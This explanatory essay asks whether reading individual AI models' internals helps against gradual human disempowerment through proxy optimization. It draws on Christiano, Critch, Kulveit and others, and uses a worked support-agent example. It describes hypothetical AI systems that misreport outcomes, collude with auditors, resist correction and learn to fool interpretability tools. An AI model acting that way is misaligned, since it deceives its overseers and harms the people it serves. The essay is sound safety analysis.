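# Interpretability of single AI models and the gradual loss of control through proxy measures

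## Slow failure through proxies, and what reading a model means

Interpretability research explains a model's behavior from its internal computations. Most of its tools work on one model at a time, which suits the search for a single dangerous system, such as one that deceives its developers. In some accounts of AI catastrophe, however, firms, markets and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. People lose the ability to steer important outcomes through many small steps, and neither a single dangerous system nor a single takeover is central to the loss. Researchers disagree about whether reading models one by one helps against this gradual loss of control.

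*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. The gradual disempowerment argument applies much the same idea to economies, cultures and states.

### Getting what one measures

The best-known version of the slow scenario is in *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Part I of the post, "You get what you measure", describes a failure without the sudden breakdown that influence-seeking systems eventually cause in Part II. It first compares two tasks that look alike. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him, see which ones work and send more of those. Someone who wants to help Bob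 decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the society he wants cannot use this trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Reducing reported crime differs from preventing crime in the same way.

Institutions already favor what they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it lets people search an enormous number of strategies for the one that scores best. When a commenter asked why AI would make an old human failing worse, Christiano replied that machine learning largely means trying many things and repeating what works, or choosing the option with the best predicted result. Both methods need a score. He granted that AI doesn't have to have this problem, but he thought it was the most likely thing to go wrong.

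People notice when proxies fail, and at first they can repair them. In the later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines an AI financial adviser that puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory's AI that colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. Developers easily repair these failures by penalizing the adviser whenever a fraud later comes to light, replacing the factory's figures with the corrected ones, auditing the auditors and adding more sensors. This works because the models have seen enough examples of fraud to avoid anything that investigators would eventually recognize as fraud, so for a while they have to behave well now to look good next year.

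The repairs stop working once people can no longer understand what they are repairing. In the story, machines come to design the factories, the sensors and the systems that check the sensors. If people delegate the work of improving their measures, that work must itself optimize something they can already measure. The only other source of better measures is human foresight, which is slow. Competition also keeps states from opting out, since a state that halts its automated economy falls behind its rivals. *What failure looks like* adds that there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer for a while.

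This is a story rather than a data-based forecast, and readers of the original post disputed it. Carl Shulman thought the halfway state was unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, and people who could not undo it would soon lose everything. Rohin Shah expected AI to strengthen human reasoning along with everything else. Christiano himself wrote in the same discussion that in his median outcome, people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

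The objections make it important to know what would stop people from correcting course. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) lists five obstacles. Actors who give up a profitable proxy fall behind those who keep it. Those who profit lobby against regulation. The evidence is ambiguous because every published indicator is rising. Society comes to depend on the systems and forgets how to do without them. The AI systems may also resist correction, since it would lower their scores. Only this last obstacle lies within the AI systems, yet Christiano has since described power-seeking by misaligned systems as the main thing that locks the problem in. If he is right, slow failure depends after all on something that a model's internals might reveal.

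### Why a proxy helps before it harms

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a small mathematical model of this pattern. In the model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy counts only some of these attributes, and the AI system takes whatever steps raise the proxy.

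Their example is a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the four values can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The figures below use this set-up, with starting values chosen for illustration and no attribute allowed to fall below zero.

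| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late optimization | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, lowering well-being from 7 to 6 frees 13 points of the budget, enough to raise revenue from 1 to about 3.7. By the last step, diversity and well-being each lose a full point, and the proxy gains only 0.14. The system has no reason to stop at the second row, because the number it optimizes is still rising.

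Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles anywhere, it settles where every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could trade away a little more of it and raise the proxy again. They also show that, under a condition on preferences and resources, true value ends up arbitrarily low if one of these attributes can fall far enough.

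That proviso matters because, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the theorem does not guarantee harm. In his example only happiness and beauty count, neither can fall below zero, and the proxy tracks happiness alone. Fully optimizing the proxy ends with a true value of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each (a value of 6) but a slight gain for one that began with 2 of each (a value of 4). Neth proposes a different condition, under which optimization does harm if the present world has some of a neglected attribute and driving that attribute to its minimum would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. This seems true of most things people care about and measure badly. However, his result concerns the long run and does not predict how soon the decline begins.

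The obvious remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain steadily if they keep pointing the system at whatever currently matters most, as long as it wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than they can react. Neth objects that this requires measuring the attributes that people could not measure in the first place. He finds it more plausible that people could follow a weaker rule, which is to optimize until things start getting worse and then stop. They would need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. In Christiano's scenario they no longer know even that, because events move too fast for them and every indicator looks fine. Interpretability becomes relevant if the models doing the optimizing contain the missing information.

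### What researchers can read inside a model

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes raw activations as opaque to human readers. To make sense of them, researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in the activations, in effect a particular way of weighting the numbers, that corresponds to a recognizable concept or behavior. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

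The simplest tool for finding such information is a probe, a small classifier. Researchers collect inputs whose correct label they know, record the model's activations on each, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates one label from the other. They can then run the probe on new inputs. A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. It can also pick up a correlation that the model never uses, as *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) warns.

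A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This is necessary because models store concepts in overlapping ways, so a single activation helps represent many unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a dictionary of 4,096 features, about 64 of which are active at a time. A variant called a crosscoder trains on two models at once so that they can be compared. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by collecting the texts that activate it most, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes. A feature may respond cleanly to one concept and still have no influence on what the model does, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the behavior changes.

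More recently, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in plain text and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Before the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated without mentioning it. Text descriptions are far easier to read than a dictionary of features, but they can be made up, so the researchers checked their cases with independent methods.

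That finding illustrates how reading a model's internals differs from testing its outputs. A test shows what a model does on the inputs the testers chose. Two models can give identical answers for different reasons, and may answer differently on an input nobody tried. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, contrasts "black-box" methods, which examine a model's outputs and written reasoning, with "white-box" methods, which inspect its activations. He argues that Anthropic needs white-box methods more than before, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models.

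An older case, the CompStat system that US police departments use to track crime, suggests why this might matter for proxies. Clarke recounts that reported crime in New York was down 80 percent one year, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40 percent. The figures differed because police had underreported or misreported crimes. Outsiders eventually found out, which Clarke attributes to human institutions being at least partly open to inspection. He argues that machine-learning systems are harder to interpret, so similar tampering could go unnoticed. Shah replied that a network is easier to inspect than a human brain, so replacing people with models one by one need not make matters worse, though replacing a whole institution with a single model probably would. Another commenter answered that one can at least ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page. The exchange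 leaves open how much of an institution's behavior can be found by inspecting any one of its parts.

### One support agent, four cases

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer its customers and trains it with a reward for every ticket it closes. The company wants problems solved, and it uses closed tickets as a proxy. For some months the two rise together, because the quickest way to close a ticket is usually to solve the problem. Once the easy improvements run out, the agent begins to close tickets after one unanswered message and to send difficult customers to a help page that doesn't solve their problem. The closure rate keeps rising while fewer people get their problems solved.

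What an interpretability researcher could find depends on where knowledge of this gap is located. Four cases cover the possibilities. They are this report's own way of ordering the evidence, and none of the authors discussed uses them.

1. **A model represents the gap and conceals it.** The agent's activations carry the information that a customer's refund never arrived, while its message to the customer and its log entry for the manager both state that the matter is settled. Its outputs are false, and a probe might contradict them.
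2. **A model represents the gap and nobody asks.** The agent's activations distinguish customers who got help from customers who gave up. It hides nothing, but the weekly report has a column for closures and none for this.
3. **No single model represents the gap.** The agent closes tickets after two days of silence, as its instructions require. A separate model sorts the replies and files many of them as spam. A third reads the falling number of open tickets and recommends cutting the telephone line. Each does its own task properly on the information it has, and the harm comes from the combination.
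4. **People already know and do not act.** Managers have seen the repeat calls and the angry reviews. Their bonuses depend on the closure rate, and their competitors report an even better one.

A company can move from one case to another. If an analyst reads the agent's activations and reports that customers are giving up, the company leaves the second case but may then be in the fourth. The second and third cases are also hard to tell apart in practice, because a failed search for a piece of information does not prove that the model lacks it.

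There are three positions on whether understanding the internals of one model at a time helps when people lose control gradually through proxies. The first is that it does, because models may contain evidence that a proxy has failed before that evidence appears in any report. The second is that the failure lies in institutions and markets, not in a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), so a company could understand its agent completely and keep rewarding closed tickets. The third is that interpretability helps in some of these cases and is of little use in the others.

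## The case for reading models in a slow failure

Reading a model can help against a slow failure only if part of the failure lies inside the model, and Christiano thinks it does. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, the researcher Wei Dai listed other ways AI could go badly, including AI-powered persuasion that drives people insane and systems that lock in mistaken values. Christiano classed both as separate problems and wrote that he was describing "what happens if we fail to solve intent alignment". He told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that an intent-aligned system is one that is trying to do what people want it to do.

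He took the same position on his 2021 story. A commenter asked whether the fault lay in each machine or in the whole ecosystem. Christiano answered that every machine in the story is misaligned, because each one searches for plans whose results people will later judge to be good, without aiming to give people what they want. He rejected the reading in which the machines try to help but their interactions prevent it. If he is right, an investigator who examined the inside of any one of these machines could in principle find something wrong with it.

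Wei Dai doubted that the problems are so separate, because mass persuasion looked to him like an extreme case of getting what one can measure. Christiano's diagnosis is also no reason to prefer interpretability to other remedies, such as better training objectives or closer supervision, so the case for reading models needs several further claims.

### The argument in five steps

1. Proxies do their damage through AI systems trained to optimize them. Christiano's stories assume this. About the real economy it is an empirical claim, and only partly true, since the police who misreported crime under CompStat needed no AI.
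2. Training leaves traces in a system's weights of what the system has learned to pursue. This is an empirical claim about neural networks.
3. A capable model often predicts the real outcome as well as the measured one. This is empirical too, and the answer probably differs from model to model.
4. Researchers can read that prediction from the model's activations before any measurement shows the gap. This is an empirical claim about their tools.
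5. At that point people can still correct course cheaply. This is an empirical claim about institutions and about the speed of events.

Some evidence supports the claim that learned objectives leave readable traces. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to identify it. His example of a flaw is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, which is close to what a badly chosen proxy encourages. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

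The investigators in this exercise did not know what flaw to expect, but in a slow failure, a company that rewards closed tickets already knows what it rewards. In the 2021 story, the machines learn exactly what their training encouraged, which is to keep everything looking good (Christiano considers this one of the story's least realistic features). An audit of their objectives would find what the developers asked for and raise no alarm. People in the story don't know the actual outcomes, such as whether a factory is making household goods or weapons. The case for reading models therefore depends mostly on whether the models contain that information.

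Training can push models to learn about the real outcome behind a proxy. Suppose the company in the support example starts penalizing its agent whenever a customer with a closed ticket calls back. The agent now scores better if it can distinguish customers it helped from customers who just stopped writing. The fraud penalties in the 2021 story have the same effect, since a model needs some idea of what investigators would find in order to avoid it. Each fix to a proxy should therefore teach the model more about the real outcome, and the model may still have that knowledge when the fixed proxy later fails. A recommender system rewarded only for clicks has much less need to represent its users' well-being, and may not represent it at all. Getting such knowledge out of a model is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which has its own research literature.

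The 2021 story also suggests where reading a model's internals would be most useful. By its later stages, people can learn what a factory makes only by asking another AI system, and training has shaped that system's answers to avoid causing trouble. AI auditors don't help, because some always report that all is well and others, trained to be more skeptical, always report a problem they can't demonstrate. A probe on the model that designed the factory would not depend on what any of these systems had learned to answer.

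### Keeping the reading out of the training

That advantage lasts only while nobody optimizes for the reading itself. Every sensor that people add in the 2021 story eventually becomes another target for the machines to optimize, and an interpretability tool could become one too. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that developers hold back from training so they can check a model fairly. He advises great caution about training production models directly on what the tools find. Even repeatedly using the results to decide how to change the training makes the tools a somewhat less independent check, though this happens far more slowly than with direct training.

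Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had earlier been more open to the idea. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), an account by the researcher Evan Hubinger that Olah called pretty accurate, lists feedback on a model's reasoning as one use of interpretability. It also quotes a warning from Olah and his co-authors that a model trained this way might learn to fool the people looking at it.

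Olah's first use for the tools is simpler. Developers inspect a model before release, and if it has learned a dangerous proxy, they discard it and train another. He calls this a mulligan, after a golfer's second try at a shot. He expects it to help quite a lot as long as the model is not actively deceiving the tools, and many slow failures would meet that condition.

How well inspection works depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose an inspection catches nine out of ten models with a harmful proxy and never rejects a good one. If half of all models have the flaw, 55 out of every 100 pass, and 5 of those (9 percent) are flawed. If competition pushes everyone toward the same bad proxy and 90 out of 100 models have the flaw, only 19 pass, and 9 of those (47 percent) are flawed. Christiano describes a market of the second kind, where the same inspection protects people much less.

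### Reviewing a model by its changes

A company that keeps retraining its support agent may release a dozen versions before anyone notices a problem, and studying each one from scratch would take a great deal of work. Programmers handle a similar difficulty with large programs by reviewing a "diff", a list of the lines that have changed since the last version. Olah proposed reviewing models in the same way. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the proposal to his OpenAI team in 2018 and to a talk he gave at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019. The hope is that reviewers could judge the safety of a new model by how it differs from the one already in use.

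The analogy is imperfect because neural networks have nothing like source code. Olah explains in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that people write ordinary software as source code and then compile it into a form that a machine can run, while training a neural network goes straight from an objective to the finished parameters. Comparing the raw weights of two models is therefore like comparing two compiled programs, and researchers first have to translate both into features. In their first attempt at such a comparison, Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the features that belonged to only one of the two models.

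According to the reference entry *Model Diffing*, some researchers use the term only for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a particular job. Fine-tuning is a natural place to look for proxies because the reward is often introduced there. Before its reward training, the support agent might respond to signs of a confused customer by asking another question. Afterwards, the same signs might lead it to close the ticket. A reviewer could see that change before enough customers had complained for a manager to notice.

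Gradual change could also cause this kind of review to fail. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it may approve twelve small changes that add up to something nobody would have approved at once. Also comparing each version with a fixed early model would guard against this, but the list of differences would grow each time.

### Whether Amodei has slow failures in mind

Amodei's essay is among the best-known arguments for interpretability. He wants the tools to work like a brain scan that finds a wide range of problems in a model. In April 2025 he said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

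He worries about models that deceive people or seek power, and about people who use models to make biological or cyber weapons. He also regrets that opacity keeps AI out of some uses where mistakes have serious consequences or the law requires an explanation, and he adds that it makes it harder to judge whether AI systems might be sentient. He does not list gradual loss of control through proxies. He comes closest when he writes that powerful AI systems will be central to the economy, technology and national security, but even there the reason he gives for needing to understand them is how much autonomy they will have.

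One of Amodei's arguments does apply to slow failures. He holds that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence of danger, and therefore hard to rally support for addressing it. He expects that any "smoking gun" evidence will most likely come from interpretability. Clarke, too, lists ambiguous evidence as an obstacle to correcting a slow failure. But the term "smoking gun" fits a model caught plotting better than it fits a support agent. Reading the agent might reveal only a prediction that many customers will be served slightly worse than last year, which is useful to know but unlikely to alarm anyone.

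### When people can no longer understand the warning

If the missing information is about the world rather than the model's motives, researchers have to learn about the world by looking inside a model. Olah also proposes a way to do this, which he calls microscope AI. Developers would train a model only to make predictions, and people would study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves. He thinks such systems are unlikely to be competitive with AI agents, which act directly.

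Filan was less convinced. In a review posted under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* about a year after it appeared, he wrote that Go players had changed their views on which openings were good by studying the moves of very strong programs, but he didn't know of anything anyone had learned about the game from the programs' internals. He also expected that inspecting every neuron by hand would not scale to larger models. Sparse autoencoders have since automated much of that search. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

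The concepts may also get harder to understand. Olah guesses that they become clearer as models improve, up to about human level, and increasingly alien after that. Hubinger thinks people could keep up for longer if AI systems helped them read the models, though in a slow failure they would have to trust those systems as well.

Christiano describes a similar limit in his replies under *What failure looks like*. He expects developers to manage the obvious part of the problem, for instance by training systems to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video. The videos will still look fine when things have gone wrong. People would have to understand "complicated facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension" to see the problem. An accurate reading of a model would not help much if it contained only facts of this kind.

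A commenter on the 2021 story asked why an inspector AI could not earn a reward by exposing the machines' plan. Christiano replied that people would train systems to explain such risks if the explanations made sense to them. For the story to work, he added, the plan must not look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. He considered this one way the story is more pessimistic than he expects.

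Reading models is therefore most promising early, while the relevant facts are still simple enough to explain. Christiano thinks most ways of corrupting sensors would pass through intermediate stages with hints that a weaker AI could recognize. In his 2021 story, watchdogs persuade people to make real changes for a while. Shah, in the discussion under Clarke's post, expects that people can still prevent the failure while AI systems are replacing individual workers, but probably not once the systems have replaced whole institutions. The earlier period would suit tools that work on one model at a time, but it may be short. The world in the 2021 story goes from slightly strange to explosive change in about three years, and Christiano's own guess was three to thirty years.

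People must also be able to act on what they learn. In the interview with Filan, Christiano says people would struggle to take work back from AI systems because they may have no other way to do it nearly as efficiently. They may also be unsure whether things are going well or badly until the systems are powerful enough to prevent people from taking the work back. Interpretability could reduce that uncertainty, but a company that learned the truth about its support agent would still need another way to answer its customers.

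## The case that the failure lies in institutions and markets

If that company's rivals run their support with AI agents and cut their prices, it may have little choice but to keep up, whatever it has learned about its own agent. Some researchers therefore look for the cause of a slow failure outside the models, in competition, in the incentives of firms and governments, and in how much both still depend on human work, none of which would change even if one model were perfectly understood.

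### What keeps a society aligned

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. A shorter version appeared at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The paper applies "alignment" to societies as well as to AI systems, so an economy or a government is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. Its argument has six claims.

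1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate actions, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the fact that these systems can't run without human labor and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
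4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

Optimizing proxies is only one part of this argument. An AI agent that pursues closed tickets harder than a human team did widens an existing gap between the measure and its purpose. The loss of implicit alignment is a different problem, because firms and governments could lose their reasons to serve people even if nobody had chosen a bad measure.

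In the economy, the mechanism is wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labor for over a century. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most have it because they can do useful work. If AI does that work and nobody redistributes the proceeds, companies have less reason to produce what people want. Total output could still grow quickly, with a growing share going to things like computing infrastructure for AI.

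Harmful ideas and practices do spread through cultures, but the worst of them tend to disappear along with the communities they ruin. This safeguard weakens once AI systems can create ideas and pass them on without human carriers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in models from other companies, though this has caused little harm.

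Finally, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. The paper compares a future state funded by AI profits to today's rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. This mechanism is the best supported of the three because such states already exist. A state with automated police and soldiers would need its citizens even less.

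Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state redistributed income to make up for lost wages, people would come to depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stopped needing their taxes.

The paper's most important claim for interpretability is that society can drift away from human interests while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Inspectors could examine every model in use at a bank, a newspaper and a ministry and find that each did exactly what its operators had specified, yet wages could still shrink as a share of the economy and the government could lose its reasons to listen to voters. The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

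This argument has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker one, "local goals" are only goals like closing support tickets. An agent that closes tickets as instructed is following its specification, but Christiano would still call it misaligned if it were not trying to help customers, so this reading is compatible with his view that the fault lies in the machines. On the stronger reading, people would lose control even if every system really tried to do what its own user wanted. Inspectors would then have much less to find, but this claim is much harder to establish.

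### The same outcome with different agents

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had argued for something close to the stronger claim four years earlier. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result no matter which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can even be easier than keeping one member from going along.

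Critch's larger example is the "production web". Companies start selling software that analyzes a business and recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find they can hand almost all of their work to it. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, begin trading mainly with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they harm consumers. By the time everyone agrees that these companies are not pursuing human well-being, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

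Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers, and nothing else important changes, because competition still rewards whoever automates the next step. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not help much, because another company would take that company's place.

Another variation changes how much governments know. In the original story, the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. In the retelling, banks automate fast enough to handle the companies' business, and governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance, so none can keep insisting on the reports alone, and the story ends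 the same way.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, recommends explaining such failures by roles and market structure before looking at particular firms. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. An interpretability researcher can't answer any of these questions by examining a model.

These stories illustrate the idea but don't test it, because Critch chose the endings. They also leave room for interpretability to help. The companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", and even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Reading those networks accurately could settle that question while there was still time to act. Critch considers work on individual agents and work on competitive pressure complementary, and arguably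 both necessary.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers reached a similar position by studying accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a property of a whole system, so an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. Roel Dobbe has applied this tradition to AI. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The same software may be safe on a dry road and dangerous in snow, so nobody could tell whether it is safe by examining the software alone. Researchers who study the safety of the most advanced AI models usually leave out the specific application and ask, for instance, whether a model could evade human control.

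In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the point about language models using the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is on the linked page, which the model that wrote the email never sees. To prevent this misuse within the model, developers would have to make it refuse to write emails, including harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put most defenses elsewhere, for example in email scanners.

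Their argument also applies to proxies when a model lacks the relevant information. Whether the support agent was right to close a ticket may depend on a refund that another department was supposed to send. If the agent has no access to payment records and no other clue, researchers can't tell from its activations whether the money arrived. This is one way the third case can arise, where no single model represents the gap between the proxy and the goal.

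The title claims more than the essay does. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to other failures, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Reward hacking is the kind of failure closest to a bad proxy. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year, objects to ruling out either the model or the system around it in advance, because some safety measures work best in one and some in the other. How much a model can know about its context also depends on how a company uses it. An agent that can look up payments, complaints and repeat calls has far more of the relevant facts than a model that only drafts emails.

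### Seeing, understanding and governing

Even a model that contains all the facts may not help people regain control. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize the assumption that anyone who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They wrote about transparency in algorithmic systems generally, not about today's interpretability tools, and their criticisms about understanding and governing apply differently to those tools.

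Interpretability researchers accept that seeing inside a model is not the same as understanding it, and they build tools to help people understand what they see. None of these tools enables people who understand a model to govern its use. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) makes the related point that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. In the support company, a report on the agent's activations needs a reader who understands it, doesn't earn a bonus on closed tickets and has the authority to change the agent's reward. If the only readers are the managers who set that reward, the company has the fourth kind of problem, in which people know and do not act.

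This seems to be the most durable part of the institutional case, because better tools do not weaken it. But it doesn't show that the tools are useless. A critical audience also needs something to criticize, and a company can dismiss complaints more easily than evidence from its own model.

### Whether well-aligned AI would repair the damage

Christiano did not accept the production web as a failure separate from misaligned AI. In his exchange with Critch, he asked why the shareholders would end up with nothing if each company's AI were aligned with them. An aligned AI chief executive could produce as efficiently as its rivals, still give the shareholders the proceeds, and tell the board where events were heading.

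Critch answered that boards would cause the problem through their own choices. At first, a board meets often with its automated chief executive to correct the system's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. Even if the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. All the boards would prefer that everyone kept the meetings, but they fail to agree to do so.

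Christiano considers a system that keeps its board content while drifting further from what the board wants a textbook case of misalignment, so he and Critch disagree partly about what the word means. They also disagree about how much holding on to human values slows growth in a competitive economy, and Christiano thinks the effect is very small. Suppose that most owners reinvest 99 percent of their income, that one owner reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on living well, and that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested. When the others are 10,000 times richer than at the start, she is about 6,900 times richer. Christiano used savings rates like these to argue that competitive pressure works far too slowly to push people aside. Critch expects companies that ignore human values to have a larger advantage early on, when a small lead in speed can decide who dominates.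 Neither has data on how large the advantage would be.

Carl Shulman expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to undo the damage. He replied to Critch that the leading powers can regulate their own companies and force a slowdown abroad, and that there are few enough of them to bargain with one another. He argued that if their AI advisers did not lie to them, leaders would learn that they were heading for their own deaths and have every reason to stop. He thought that reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove "a supermajority of the risk". He accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but considered this unlikely.

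His argument is stronger for the end of Critch's story, where everyone dies, than for a loss of control that leaves people comfortable. A leader whose adviser reports that citizens will have slightly less influence next year has no emergency to respond to, and may welcome the news. Honest advice also works only if people ask for it and are willing to act on it. Yet if Shulman is right, interpretability becomes more important, because the outcome depends on whether the advisers are telling the truth.

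A related doubt is whether humanity would lose control at all. If AI-run companies act for their owners, power might simply pass to a small group of rich people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning capital is evidently not enough to keep power during rapid growth. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example doesn't show that humanity as a whole could lose power to machines.

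### Whether societies have corrected bad measures before

People often notice when optimization produces nonsense, which is somewhat reassuring. In the 1940s, George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a widely used optimization method, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

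Dantzig could correct the mistake easily because he saw the plan before anyone carried it out, understood at once what was wrong and would have had to eat the result himself. When an AI system acts on its own plans, people lose the chance to check them first, and complexity can keep people from seeing at once what is wrong. The personal stake disappears when one person sets the measure and others live with the consequences, as in the support company.

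Clarke looked for cases in which people failed to correct course. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, although researchers dispute some of the evidence. But farming supported larger groups, which displaced smaller ones. After some generations, farming communities had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and had probably lost many of the skills.

His closest parallel is the colonization of New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and each tribe had a strong reason to exchange land for guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. As a result, the Māori as a whole lost land and influence. In 1848 alone, the British bought over 30 percent of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, the British turned to broken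 agreements, confiscation and war. A chief who understood a British trader's intentions perfectly would still have needed guns to protect his tribe from its neighbors.

These examples show that people can lose control of their future gradually, through choices that make sense at the time. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Clarke chose cases that fit his argument, calls the evidence far from decisive and suggests searching for cases in which the same pressures did not lock anything in. In a milder example he gives, the pressure on academics to publish distorts research, but a good deal of valuable work continues and nobody has an obviously better system.

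Kulveit and colleagues have a more basic reply to the argument from history. Even the worst governments and economies of the past needed people to run them, which gave people some influence, and such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI removes that dependence, past recoveries are a poor guide to future ones. The reply may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to check in advance, since no society has yet been through the change it describes.

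### Conflict, backlash and uneven change

Petr Jedlička, at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes the mechanisms themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Jedlička objects that both contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat the public as onlookers while society moves toward catastrophe. He thinks people will interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back.

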